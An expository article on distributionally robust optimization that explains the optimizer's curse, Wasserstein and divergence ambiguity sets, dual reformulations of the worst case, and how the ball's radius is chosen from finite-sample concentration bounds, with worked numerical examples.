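# Distributionally robust optimization from samples and how its radius is set

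## Why not simply choose the decision that did best on the data?

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions when the decision-maker does not know the relevant probabilities exactly. For example, a shop orders stock before it learns what customers want, and an investor buys a portfolio before the returns arrive. Both usually have past observations, but neither knows the probability distribution of demand or returns. The decision-maker forms a set of distributions that fit the observations well enough, finds the highest expected cost of each possible decision under any distribution in the set, and chooses the decision for which that cost is lowest. The method belongs to operations research and statistics and is increasingly popular in machine learning. Much of the debate about it concerns the size of the set. Enlarging the set makes the decision less vulnerable to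 accidents of the sample, but a large set also guards against distributions that the data make very unlikely.

### The sample average approximation

The underlying problem is the stochastic program, which George Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale introduced independently in 1955, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recount. Write x for the decision, ξ for the uncertain quantity (a list of d numbers, say the demand for d products) and ℓ(x, ξ) for the loss, meaning the cost of decision x when the uncertain quantity turns out to be ξ. If ξ follows the true distribution P, the task is to

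minimize over x: E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)],

where E_P stands for the average under P. The catch is that nobody sees P. The decision-maker has only N independent observations from it, ξ₁, …, ξ_N.

The obvious substitute for P is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations probability 1/N. Putting it in place of P turns the problem into

minimize over x: (1/N) · [ℓ(x, ξ₁) + … + ℓ(x, ξ_N)].

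Operations researchers call choosing the decision that did best on the data the sample average approximation, and machine learning researchers call it empirical risk minimization. Ordinary least-squares regression is an example. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, attribute the method's popularity to two properties. Under mild conditions, its optimal value and optimal decision both converge to the true ones as N grows, and a computer can solve it quickly for many loss functions. But the method was designed mainly for settings where the analyst knows P and can easily simulate new samples, not for a decision-maker who has 25 historical observations and cannot get more.

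### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm compares ten suppliers, each with a true average cost of 100 per delivery and a standard deviation of 20, and has records of 25 deliveries from each. The average of 25 deliveries has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4, so most of the ten sample averages fall between 92 and 108. The firm picks the supplier with the lowest. If the averages are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, at about 100 − 1.54 × 4 = 93.8. The chosen supplier therefore looks about 6 cheaper per delivery than it is, even though each supplier's sample average is an unbiased estimate of its true cost.

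Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The disappointment comes from selecting the best-looking estimate, which tends to be too optimistic by chance. Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), put the expected disappointment for equally good options at 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

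The proof takes one line. Let w be the option with the lowest sample average and b the option with the lowest true expected loss. Write L for true expected losses and A for sample averages. Then

L_w − A_w ≥ L_b − A_w ≥ L_b − A_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because b has the lowest true loss, and the right-hand one because w has the lowest sample average. Since A_b is unbiased, the last term averages zero over repeated samples, so the winner's true loss is on average at least as high as its sample average. This argument doesn't require normality, independence or a finite number of options.

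The forecast is worst when all the options are equally good. When their true values differ, the decision-maker picks the best option more often, and that option's own average is unbiased. The expected disappointment therefore shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than the original paper suggested, because its simulation contained an error. In the corrected figures, published a year later (Smith and Winkler 2007, *Correction to*), three options whose true values lie one standard error apart still produce an expected disappointment of 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.22 in the original, and the decision-maker finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the disappointment falls to 0.07. Positive correlation between the estimates also reduces it. This matters for the sample average approximation, which usually scores every decision on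 the same N observations, so the estimates for neighbouring decisions rise and fall together.

Increasing the data from 25 to 100 deliveries per supplier only halves the gap, to about three points. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) notes that the downward bias of the optimal value shrinks steadily as the sample grows, but in many cases in its numerical experiments the bias was still significant in large samples. According to *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (2018), the bias can come arbitrarily close to the order of 1/√N, the order of the sampling error itself. The chance of being too optimistic need not shrink at all. In the supplier example, the winning average is below 100 unless all ten averages are above 100, and the probability of that is 1 in 1,024 whether each supplier has 25 deliveries on record or 25 million. *Smoothed f-Divergence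 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) makes the same point in general and connects it with overfitting in machine learning. The sample average of the chosen decision is its training loss, its expected loss under P is its test loss, and the curse is the tendency of the test loss to exceed the training loss.

With ten identical suppliers, the firm loses nothing by its choice, but it budgets 93.8 for something that costs 100. In other problems, the choice itself is poor. Bertsimas and colleagues point to portfolio selection, where small changes in the data can produce large changes in the sample-optimal portfolio, because optimization favors assets that look better in the sample than they are.

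One possible correction is to add a safety margin to the winning average, but adding the same margin to every decision leaves their ranking unchanged, so this corrects the forecast and not the choice. Liu and colleagues add that the usual formulas for the margin require a measure of how complex the whole family of loss functions is, and often give a larger margin than the problem needs. Another option is to choose the decision on half of the data and score it on the other half. The score is then unbiased, but the choice is based on only N/2 observations. Bertsimas and colleagues also show that the usual confidence bound on the score, which relies on Student's t-distribution, can fail badly even for ordinary distributions. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, in which the analyst pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation. This removes the curse if the prior is right, but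 Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from.

### Optimizing against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization needs no prior and uses all of the data for the choice. The decision-maker replaces the single empirical distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒜, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one, and solves

minimize over x: the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)] over all Q in 𝒜.

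Most of these sets are balls. A ball contains every distribution within a fixed distance, called the radius, of a central reference distribution, which is nearly always the empirical one. There are many ways to measure distance between distributions, but a case with only two outcomes is simple enough not to need them.

A builder can use method A, which costs 80 on a dry day and 200 on a wet day, or method B, which costs 95 on a dry day and 105 on a wet day. One of the past ten days was wet. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose chance of a wet day is within the radius of the observed 10 per cent. For either method, the worst case is the distribution in the set with the highest chance of a wet day.

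| Radius | Worst expected cost of A | Worst expected cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 96 | A |
| 0.05 | 98 | 96.5 | B |
| 0.10 | 104 | 97 | B |
| 0.90 | 200 | 105 | B |

At radius zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution, and the problem is the sample average approximation. At radius 0.90, the set contains a distribution under which every day is wet. The builder then plans for the worst outcome and would do so after any other sample, so the data no longer affect the decision. Between these radii, a larger radius adds more to the cost of a decision whose loss depends more on the uncertain quantity. This is why the choice switches from A to B. A uniform safety margin could not cause the switch, because it would add the same amount to both. B is cheaper if the true chance of a wet day exceeds about 13.6 per cent; otherwise, the builder has paid for protection that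 was not needed.

Judging a decision by its worst expectation also has a basis in decision theory. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture, a preference that expected utility theory has trouble explaining. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 maxmin expected utility theory explains it by assuming that the agent holds a set of distributions and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Kuhn and colleagues count that theory among the foundations of distributionally robust optimization. In the theory, the set expresses the agent's own attitude. A statistician instead wants to derive the set from the sample, so they need to say what a good set should achieve.

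### Certificate, reliability and coverage

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, define the out-of-sample performance of a decision as its expected loss under P, which the decision-maker can never compute. They use the optimal value of the robust problem as an upper bound on this loss and call that value the certificate. In the builder's problem with radius 0.10, the certificate is 97. Because the certificate depends on the sample, it can fall below the true expected loss of the chosen decision. Its reliability is the probability, over repeated samples, that it is at least as large as that loss. The aim is to make the certificate as low as possible while keeping its reliability at least 1 − β, where β is the failure probability that the decision-maker will accept. The certificate should be low because any large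 enough number would be a safe bound, however uninformative.

The standard way to ensure reliability is through coverage, the probability over repeated samples that the ambiguity set contains P. When the set contains P, the chosen decision's expected loss under P cannot exceed its largest expected loss over the set, which is the certificate. So if coverage is at least 1 − β, reliability is too. This argument holds for every loss function at once, regardless of how the decision-maker chose the decision, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate the guarantee.

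The certificate can be reliable even when the set misses the true distribution. Suppose the true chance of a wet day is 15 per cent, so that the true expected cost is 98 for A and 96.5 for B, and the builder repeatedly draws ten new days and applies a radius of 0.10. The set contains the true distribution when the sample has one or two wet days, which happens 62 per cent of the time. The certificate is too low only when the sample has no wet days, which happens 20 per cent of the time and leads the builder to choose A with a certificate of 92. Reliability is therefore 80 per cent. The difference comes from samples with three or more wet days, where the set misses the true distribution but overstates the chance of rain, so the certificate is too high instead of too low. The plain sample average, treated as a certificate, would be reliable 46 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude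 that a set built for coverage is generally larger than the bound on the loss requires. Researchers disagree about how much smaller it can safely be.

Bertsimas and colleagues set out three properties that a data-driven method should have, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn adopted them:

- a finite-sample guarantee, meaning a reliability of at least 1 − β at the actual N and not only in the limit;
- asymptotic consistency, meaning that the certificate and the decision converge to the true optimum as N grows;
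- tractability, meaning that a computer can solve the robust problem in reasonable time.

The sample average approximation converges and is tractable, but outside special cases it offers no useful guarantee at a given N. A larger radius makes the guarantee more reliable, but a radius that never shrinks can prevent convergence to the best decision. If the true chance of a wet day is 10 per cent and the builder keeps the radius at 0.10, the robust choice is still B after a million days of records, at a true cost of 96 against 92 for A. The radius therefore has to shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the certificate stays reliable at each sample size.

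### From known moments to balls around the data

The method is older than this statistical programme. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) studied what is now called the newsvendor problem, in which a seller buys stock before demand is known and anything unsold is worthless. Scarf assumed that only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand are known, and sought the order that maximizes the worst-case expected profit over all distributions with those values. For an item bought at c and sold at s, the answer is μ + (σ/2)(√((s−c)/c) − √(c/(s−c))), provided the profit margin is wide enough to make ordering worthwhile. With mean demand 100, standard deviation 20, cost 1 and price 5, the seller orders 115. For decades, most work in the field followed Scarf in defining the set of distributions by moments such as means and variances. Delage and Ye's *Distributionally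 Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (2010) accounted for error in estimating the moments by deriving a confidence region for the mean and covariance from the data, which gives a finite-sample guarantee. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set does not generally shrink to P as the number of observations grows, and the robust decision need not converge to the true optimum.

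Balls around the empirical distribution do not have this defect, since their radius can go to zero. In 2007 Pflug and Wozabal posed a portfolio problem over a ball in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. They left the radius to the user, and the available solution methods were slow and could miss the optimum. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, by Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011, journal version 2013), covers uncertain quantities that take finitely many values. It uses divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities, and derives the radius from the large-sample theory of goodness-of-fit tests. It also shows that most of the resulting problems are tractable. For Wasserstein balls, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (journal version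 2018) reduced the robust problem to a finite convex program, often a linear one, for many common loss functions. They also gave a formula for calculating a radius with guaranteed coverage from N and β.

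## What is a ball of distributions around a sample, and how is its worst case found?

Researchers use two main kinds of ball, which differ in how an imagined opponent can change the data. A Wasserstein ball lets the opponent move observations to new values, while a divergence ball only lets the opponent change how much weight each observation gets. The kind of ball therefore determines which distributions it can contain and which decisions the robust problem discourages. The sample 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 can illustrate both kinds. Its mean is 10 and its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, is 2.

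### Moving the data: the Wasserstein distance

Picture a distribution as a pile of earth. A transport plan specifies how much earth to carry from each place in one pile to each place in another. Formally, a plan Π from Q to Q′ is a joint distribution of two quantities, ξ and ξ′, whose separate distributions are Q and Q′. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

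W(Q, Q′) = the smallest value of E_Π[‖ξ − ξ′‖] over all plans Π from Q to Q′.

The analyst chooses the norm ‖·‖ that measures the distance between two values of the uncertain quantity. If each value is a list of d numbers, the norm could be the Euclidean length of their difference or the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

If every observation in the five-point sample rises by 0.5, the new distribution lies at a distance of 0.5 from the old one. If 12 rises to 14.5 and the rest stay put, the distance is again 0.5, because a fifth of the mass travels 2.5. To be sure that no cheaper plan exists, one can use a second formula, which Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved:

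W(Q, Q′) = the largest value of E_Q[f] − E_Q′[f] over all functions f that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

Half of the proof is short. Under any plan, the difference between the two averages of f equals the average of f(ξ) − f(ξ′), which is at most the average distance travelled. Every such f therefore gives a lower bound on the distance. In the example, f(ξ) = ξ gives a bound of 0.5, so both plans have the smallest possible average distance.

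Suppose a loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most some number L per unit of distance. The second formula then implies that its expected values under two distributions at distance ε differ by at most Lε. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) uses this to bound the worst case over a ball before computing it exactly.

The type-p Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of the distance that probability mass moves, then takes the p-th root, so a larger p gives long moves more weight. The type-∞ distance is the limit as p grows, and it counts only the longest move. Where no type is given, the distance is type 1.

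### Reweighting the data: divergences

A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same values. It starts from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. If the reference distribution gives probability p_j to value j and Q gives it q_j, the φ-divergence of Q from the reference is the sum of p_j · φ(q_j / p_j). When the reference is the empirical distribution of N distinct observations, every p_j is 1/N and the ratio is N·q_j. Two choices of φ matter most here:

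- Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and the sum simplifies to Σ q_j log(N·q_j).
- The chi-square divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)², which gives (1/N) Σ (N·q_j − 1)².

Kuhn and colleagues define chi-square this way in their 2024 survey, but the version in the Cressie–Read family of divergences has an extra factor of ½. A radius of 0.1 under their definition is therefore 0.05 under the Cressie–Read one.

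Both divergences are infinite if Q gives any probability to a value that the sample lacks. If the builder from the earlier example sees ten dry days and no wet ones, a relative-entropy or chi-square ball of any radius contains only one distribution, under which it never rains. Reversing the roles of the two distributions removes this problem. The reversed relative entropy defines what Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. For a quantity with finitely many values, this set contains every distribution that makes the observed data likely enough. After ten dry days, a likelihood set with radius 0.1 includes every chance of rain up to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent.

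### What each ball contains

A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point, so it shares no mass with the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that if P is continuous, a relative-entropy ball around the sample contains it with probability zero. Other divergences have the same problem because two distributions with no common mass are as far apart as the divergence allows, so a ball that contains a continuous distribution must contain every distribution. The coverage argument for reliability fails for these balls when the data are continuous, although they can have other kinds of guarantee.

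A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains continuous distributions. For example, suppose each of the five observations is spread evenly over an interval that extends 1 to either side. This moves the mass by 0.5 on average, so a ball with ε = 0.5 contains the resulting distribution, which has a density on the range from 7 to 13. The ball also contains distributions that put a little probability on values far outside the data.

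How far outside the mass can go depends on the ball's type. With ε = 0.5, an opponent can move 1 per cent of the mass 50 units in a type-1 ball, 5 units in a type-2 ball and half a unit in a type-∞ ball. At equal radius, a ball of a higher type is smaller. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this as a trade-off. Balls of higher type stay closer to the data, but from type 2 upwards they exclude every distribution with infinite variance, which may be the kind an investor worried about market crashes most wants to include. A type-1 ball requires only a finite mean, so it may include distributions too spread out to resemble the sample.

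### Finding the worst case by putting a price on distance

The robust problem requires finding the largest expected loss over infinitely many distributions. Even checking whether a given distribution is in the ball can be hard. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues note that computing the distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points is intractable in high dimensions. However, the worst case can be found without that check. Let ℓ(ξ) be the loss for a fixed decision. The derivation below follows Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn except in its last step.

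First, describe the opponent's choice by what happens to each observation. Any plan that starts from the empirical distribution takes the mass 1/N at ξ_i and spreads it according to some distribution Q_i. The opponent therefore maximizes

(1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ)], subject to (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[‖ξ − ξ_i‖] ≤ ε.

Next, replace the limit on distance with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit. Any plan within the budget has some distance to spare or none, so adding λ times the unused distance can only raise the total. The expected loss is therefore at most

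λε + (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖].

Then notice that the observations no longer compete for a shared budget. The average of ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖ under Q_i cannot exceed its largest value at a single point, and the opponent can get as close to that value as they like by sending all the mass there. This gives an upper bound for every λ, and the best of these bounds is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λε + (1/N) Σ sup over ξ of (ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖).

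It remains to show that this bound equals the worst case. Let V(ε) be the worst-case expected loss at radius ε, and suppose that it is finite. Mixing two plans half and half averages their costs and their expected losses, so V is a concave function of the budget. For any ε > 0, some straight line therefore touches V at ε and never falls below it. Let λ be the slope of this line, which is not negative because a larger budget never lowers V. A plan with cost c and expected loss v then satisfies v ≤ V(c) ≤ V(ε) + λ(c − ε), so v − λc ≤ V(ε) − λε. Since this holds for every plan, including the one that maximizes v − λc, the upper bound at this λ is at most V(ε), and so equals it.

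Suppose the five observations are river levels and a flood wall fails at 13 or higher. The loss is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The wall never failed in the sample, but the worst-case probability of failure in a type-1 ball with ε = 0.5 is 0.35. The opponent first moves the observation at 12 up to 13, which uses 0.2 of the budget and adds 0.2 to the probability. The remaining 0.3 is enough to move three-quarters of the mass at 11, which adds another 0.15. The formula gives the same answer at λ = ½, the rate at which a little more budget would raise the probability. The first term is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Only the observation at 12 makes a positive contribution to the second term, 1 − ½ = 0.5, which averages to 0.1 over the sample. A relative-entropy or chi-square ball of any radius would put the probability of failure at zero.

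The worst-case distribution here splits just one observation, which is typical according to the 2019 tutorial. Whenever some distribution in the ball attains the worst case, one on at most N + 1 points also attains it. If the loss is concave, the opponent only has to move each observation, without splitting any.

For a type-p ball, the formula uses ε^p instead of ε and the p-th power of the distance instead of the distance. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) states a version that only requires the loss to be measurable and its sample average to be above minus infinity.

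### Convex losses: a penalty on steepness

The formula simplifies further if the loss is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any value in d-dimensional space. Let L be the steepness of the loss, the smallest number such that the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance.

If λ is at least L, moving an observation costs at least as much as it gains, so the best place for it is where it already is, and the supremum equals ℓ(ξ_i). If λ is below L, there are two points between which the loss rises by more than λ per unit of distance. The slope of a convex function never falls along a line, so the loss continues to rise at least that fast beyond the second point, and the supremum is infinite. The cheapest price that works is therefore λ = L, and

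worst-case expected loss = sample average + ε · L.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this for type-1 balls. If the loss equals the observation, L is 1, so for the five observations the worst case over a ball with ε = 0.5 is 10.5. The opponent can reach it by adding 0.5 to every observation or by adding 2.5 to the largest. Without convexity, the right-hand side is still an upper bound for any Lipschitz loss, but it can be loose. If the only observation is 0 and the loss is −|ξ|, the bound is ε, while the true worst case is 0, because every move lowers the loss.

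Robustness discourages steep losses because, by the formula, the decision-maker minimizes the sample average plus a penalty that grows with the sensitivity of the loss to the uncertain quantity. For example, an investor may split money between two assets with average returns of 8 and 6 per cent. The loss is minus the portfolio's return, and its steepness is a norm of the portfolio weights. When distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two returns, that norm is the larger of the two weights. Once the better asset has at least half the money, moving more into it gains 2 points of average return per unit of weight and adds ε points of penalty. The investor therefore puts everything into the better asset when the radius ε is below 2 percentage points, and splits the money equally when ε is above 2. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal found in 2012 that an equal split also becomes optimal as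 the radius grows with many assets and for a broad class of problems.

The penalty depends on the norm the investor chooses, however. If the investor instead measures distance by the largest change in any single return, the steepness becomes the sum of the weights, which is 1 for every portfolio that invests all the money without short sales. All these portfolios then have the same penalty, so the robust choice is the sample-optimal portfolio at every radius.

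The newsvendor problem has the same property. A seller who buys x units at 1 each and sells them at 5 each has a loss of x − 5·min(x, demand), whose steepness is 5 for any order x. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit Vishal Gupta with observing that in such problems, the robust and sample average decisions coincide for every ε. The robust problem raises the certificate without changing the decision. They suggest that this could explain why the sample average does surprisingly well in these problems.

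### When the problem becomes a linear program

A computer cannot search over every ξ, so the supremum for each observation must be put in a form it can solve. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the loss is the largest of K concave functions and that the possible values of ξ form a closed convex set. For each observation and each of the K functions, the inner problem then maximizes a concave function minus a distance, which is a convex optimization problem. Duality turns these maximizations into constraints, and the worst case becomes one finite convex program.

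If each piece is a linear function a_k · ξ + b_k and ξ can take any value, the program is

minimize λε + (1/N) Σ s_i, subject to s_i ≥ a_k · ξ_i + b_k and λ ≥ ‖a_k‖_* for every i and k,

where ‖a_k‖_* is the steepness of the k-th piece. This becomes a linear program if distance is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them. It remains one if a finite list of linear inequalities describes the possible values of ξ, at the cost of some extra variables for each observation and piece. Its size grows with N and K but not with ε, so a more cautious decision-maker does not face a harder computation.

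Many practical losses have this form, including the newsvendor loss and portfolio criteria that combine the average loss with the average of the worst losses. A linear program can also compute the worst-case probability of leaving a safe region bounded by flat faces, as in the flood-wall example. If the loss is a sum over T periods, each with K pieces, writing it as one maximum takes K^T pieces, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a version of the program whose size grows only with N·K·T.

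To choose the decision as well as evaluate it, the analyst needs the whole program to be convex in x. It is convex if the loss is a maximum of linear pieces whose slopes and intercepts depend linearly on x, but the programs for worst-case probabilities generally become non-convex once the decision enters them. Computing the steepness of a loss can also be NP-hard, even when the loss is convex. The 2019 tutorial gives an example in which the loss is the sum of a linear term and the Euclidean length of a transformed ξ, and distance is the largest single change.

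### The chi-square ball: a penalty on variance

For a chi-square ball, the worst case follows from one inequality. Write the loss at observation i as ℓ_i, the sample mean of the losses as m and their sample variance as v. Let the opponent's weights be q_i = (1 + u_i)/N. The weights sum to 1, so the average of the u_i is zero, and the ball requires the average of u_i² to be at most r. The expected loss under the new weights is

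m + (1/N) Σ u_i (ℓ_i − m).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most the root of the average of u_i² times the root of the average of (ℓ_i − m)², which gives

worst-case expected loss ≤ m + √(r · v).

The two sides are equal when u_i = √r (ℓ_i − m)/√v, so the opponent adds weight in proportion to how far a loss lies above the mean. Weights cannot be negative, so this choice is allowed only if √r times the gap between the mean and the lowest loss is at most √v. Kuhn and colleagues' survey gives the general inequality behind this result: the squared change in any bounded function's mean is at most the chi-square divergence times the function's variance under the reference distribution.

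For losses 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 with r = 0.1, the worst-case expected loss is 10 + √0.2 ≈ 10.447. A relative-entropy ball with half the radius gives almost the same answer, because relative entropy is about half the chi-square divergence for small changes in the weights. The worst-case weights in the relative-entropy ball are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ) for a suitable λ, so they are always positive.

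| Ball | Points | Weights | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.2 each | 10 |
| Chi-square, r = 0.1 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.111, 0.155, 0.200, 0.245, 0.289 | 10.447 |
| Relative entropy, r = 0.05 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.121, 0.151, 0.190, 0.239, 0.299 | 10.445 |
| Wasserstein, ε = 0.5 | 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 | 0.2 each | 10.5 |

The square-root formula holds for these losses up to r = 0.5, where the weight on 8 reaches zero. Beyond such a point it overstates the worst case and can rank decisions wrongly. Suppose one decision has a loss of 10 at each of five observations, and another has a loss of 10 at four of them and 0 at the fifth. The second decision's loss is never higher than the first's. But the zero raises the variance of its losses to 16 while lowering their mean to 8, so at r = 0.5 the formula gives 8 + √8 ≈ 10.83, compared with 10 for the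 first decision. The true worst case over the ball is 10 for both, because an average with non-negative weights cannot exceed its largest term.

The analyst can avoid this error by solving the robust problem instead of minimizing the formula. For any φ, pricing the divergence at λ and introducing a second variable η for the condition that the weights sum to 1 gives

minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of: λr + η + (λ/N) Σ φ*((ℓ_i − η)/λ),

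where φ*(t) is the largest value of st − φ(s) over s ≥ 0. This enforces non-negative weights automatically, and if the loss is convex in the decision, the whole problem is convex too.

A chi-square ball thus penalizes losses that vary across the observations, while a Wasserstein ball penalizes losses that are steep, even where there are no data. For example, a loss of 10·max(0, ξ − 12) is zero at all five observations, so its sample variance is zero and a chi-square ball of any radius gives a worst case of zero. Its steepness is 10, so a Wasserstein ball with ε = 0.5 gives a worst case of 5. Conversely, if the observations were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and the loss were the observation itself, the Wasserstein penalty would still be 0.5, but the chi-square penalty at r = 0.1 would rise from 0.447 to √5 ≈ 2.24. Wasserstein balls suit a decision-maker who worries about values not yet seen, provided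 that the chosen distance reflects which values are plausible. Divergence balls need no such distance, but their worst case does not depend on the loss between or beyond the observations.

### Limits on the data and losses that grow quickly

The steepness formula assumes that ξ can take any value, so sometimes its worst case relies on impossible values or no distribution attains it. For example, with a single observation at 0 and a loss of max(0, ξ − 1), the formula gives a worst case of ε. Moving a mass of 1/n to the point εn gives an expected loss of ε − 1/n, which approaches ε as n grows, but no distribution in the ball reaches ε. If ξ cannot exceed 2 and ε is below 2, the worst case is ε/2, attained by moving a mass of ε/2 to 2.

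Such limits can change the decision as well as the certificate. In the newsvendor example with past demands of 8 to 12 and ε = 0.5, the formula adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the loss of every order. For an order of 5, however, the opponent can approach this penalty only by moving a tiny probability mass far below zero, because all five past demands exceed 5 and a small fall in demand costs the seller nothing. If demand cannot be negative, the opponent's best move is from 8 to 0, which adds 25 to the loss for 8 units of distance, so the penalty is only 0.5 × 25/8, or about 1.56. For an order of 10, the penalty remains 2.5 because the opponent can lower demands that are already at or below 10. Ruling out negative demand therefore makes the robust problem favour smaller orders.

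Losses that grow faster than distance cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose there is one observation at 0 and the loss is ξ². Moving a mass of ε/ρ to the point ρ gives a distribution at type-1 distance ε from the original, however large ρ is, but the expected loss is (ε/ρ)·ρ² = ερ, which grows without limit. A type-1 ball of any positive radius therefore gives an infinite worst case, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out. The dual formula is also infinite, because ξ² eventually exceeds λ|ξ| for every λ. Stefansson and colleagues note that in linear regression with squared loss, the worst case is infinite for every type below 2.

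One remedy is to bound the uncertain quantity. If it must lie between 0 and 20, the worst-case mean square in a type-1 ball with ε = 0.5 is 118, compared with 102 in the sample. Raising the upper limit to 30 increases the worst case to 123, so the certificate depends on a bound that the analyst may have little data to justify. The other remedy is a type-2 ball, in which the penalty for a move also grows with the square of the distance. The opponent can then raise the root mean square of the observations by at most ε, from √102 ≈ 10.10 to 10.60, so the worst-case mean square is about 112.

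The same reasoning applies to a regression that predicts an outcome y from a list of inputs using coefficients β. If the opponent can move the inputs but not the outcomes, a type-2 ball gives a worst-case mean squared error of

(root mean squared error on the sample + ε‖β‖_*)².

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the expression inside the brackets. When distance is measured by the largest change in any one input, ‖β‖_* is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the method is the square-root Lasso, which statisticians developed to penalize large coefficients without knowing the noise level. The radius of the ball then equals the strength of the penalty.

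## How large must a Wasserstein ball be to contain the true distribution?

To choose a radius with a stated coverage, the decision-maker needs to know how far the empirical distribution is likely to be from P. If the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most ε with probability 1 − β, a ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution contains P with the same probability. Statisticians had studied this distance since the 1960s, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used one of their results to derive a radius. The guarantee is very general, but with more than a few uncertain quantities the ball is often too large to be useful.

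### From a tail bound to a radius

The derivation starts with an assumption about extreme values. For some exponent a > 1, the average

A = E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)]

must be finite, so large values have to become rare faster than exponentially. Any distribution on a bounded range satisfies this condition, and so does the normal distribution, for any a below 2. The exponential, lognormal and Student's t-distributions do not. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn defend the assumption by pointing out that heavy tails cause trouble for the sample average approximation too, since the average loss of even a single fixed decision may then fail to converge to its expected loss.

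Write P_N for the empirical distribution of N independent observations. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure*, proved that under this assumption the probability that W(P, P_N) is at least ε is no more than

- c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(d, 2)) if ε ≤ 1,
- c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^a) if ε > 1.

The bound holds at every sample size. The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on d, a and A. In two dimensions, (ε/log(2 + 1/ε))² replaces ε² in the first line.

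The radius comes from setting the bound equal to the failure probability β and solving for ε. Taking logarithms in the first line gives c₂ N ε^max(d, 2) = log(c₁/β), and so

ε = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(d, 2)).

This applies once N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, which makes the expression in brackets at most 1. For smaller samples, the second line applies, with exponent 1/a. Newer methods, such as the one in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), still usually start from this formula.

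### What the radius guarantees

By construction, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β, so by the coverage argument the certificate's reliability is at least 1 − β. Whenever the ball contains P, the certificates for all losses are valid. Suppose a firm uses the same demand records to order stock, hire staff and buy insurance. With one ball at β = 0.05, all three certificates hold together with probability at least 95 per cent, whereas three separate 95 per cent guarantees would only ensure a joint probability of at least 85 per cent.

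Coverage also limits how much the robust decision can lose by its caution. Suppose the loss of every decision changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let J* be the lowest true expected loss that any decision achieves. If P is in the ball, every other distribution in the ball is within 2ε of P, because each is within ε of the sample. The best decision's worst-case loss is then at most J* + 2Lε, and the certificate, being the lowest worst-case loss, cannot exceed that. This gives

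J* ≤ true expected loss of the robust decision ≤ certificate ≤ J* + 2Lε.

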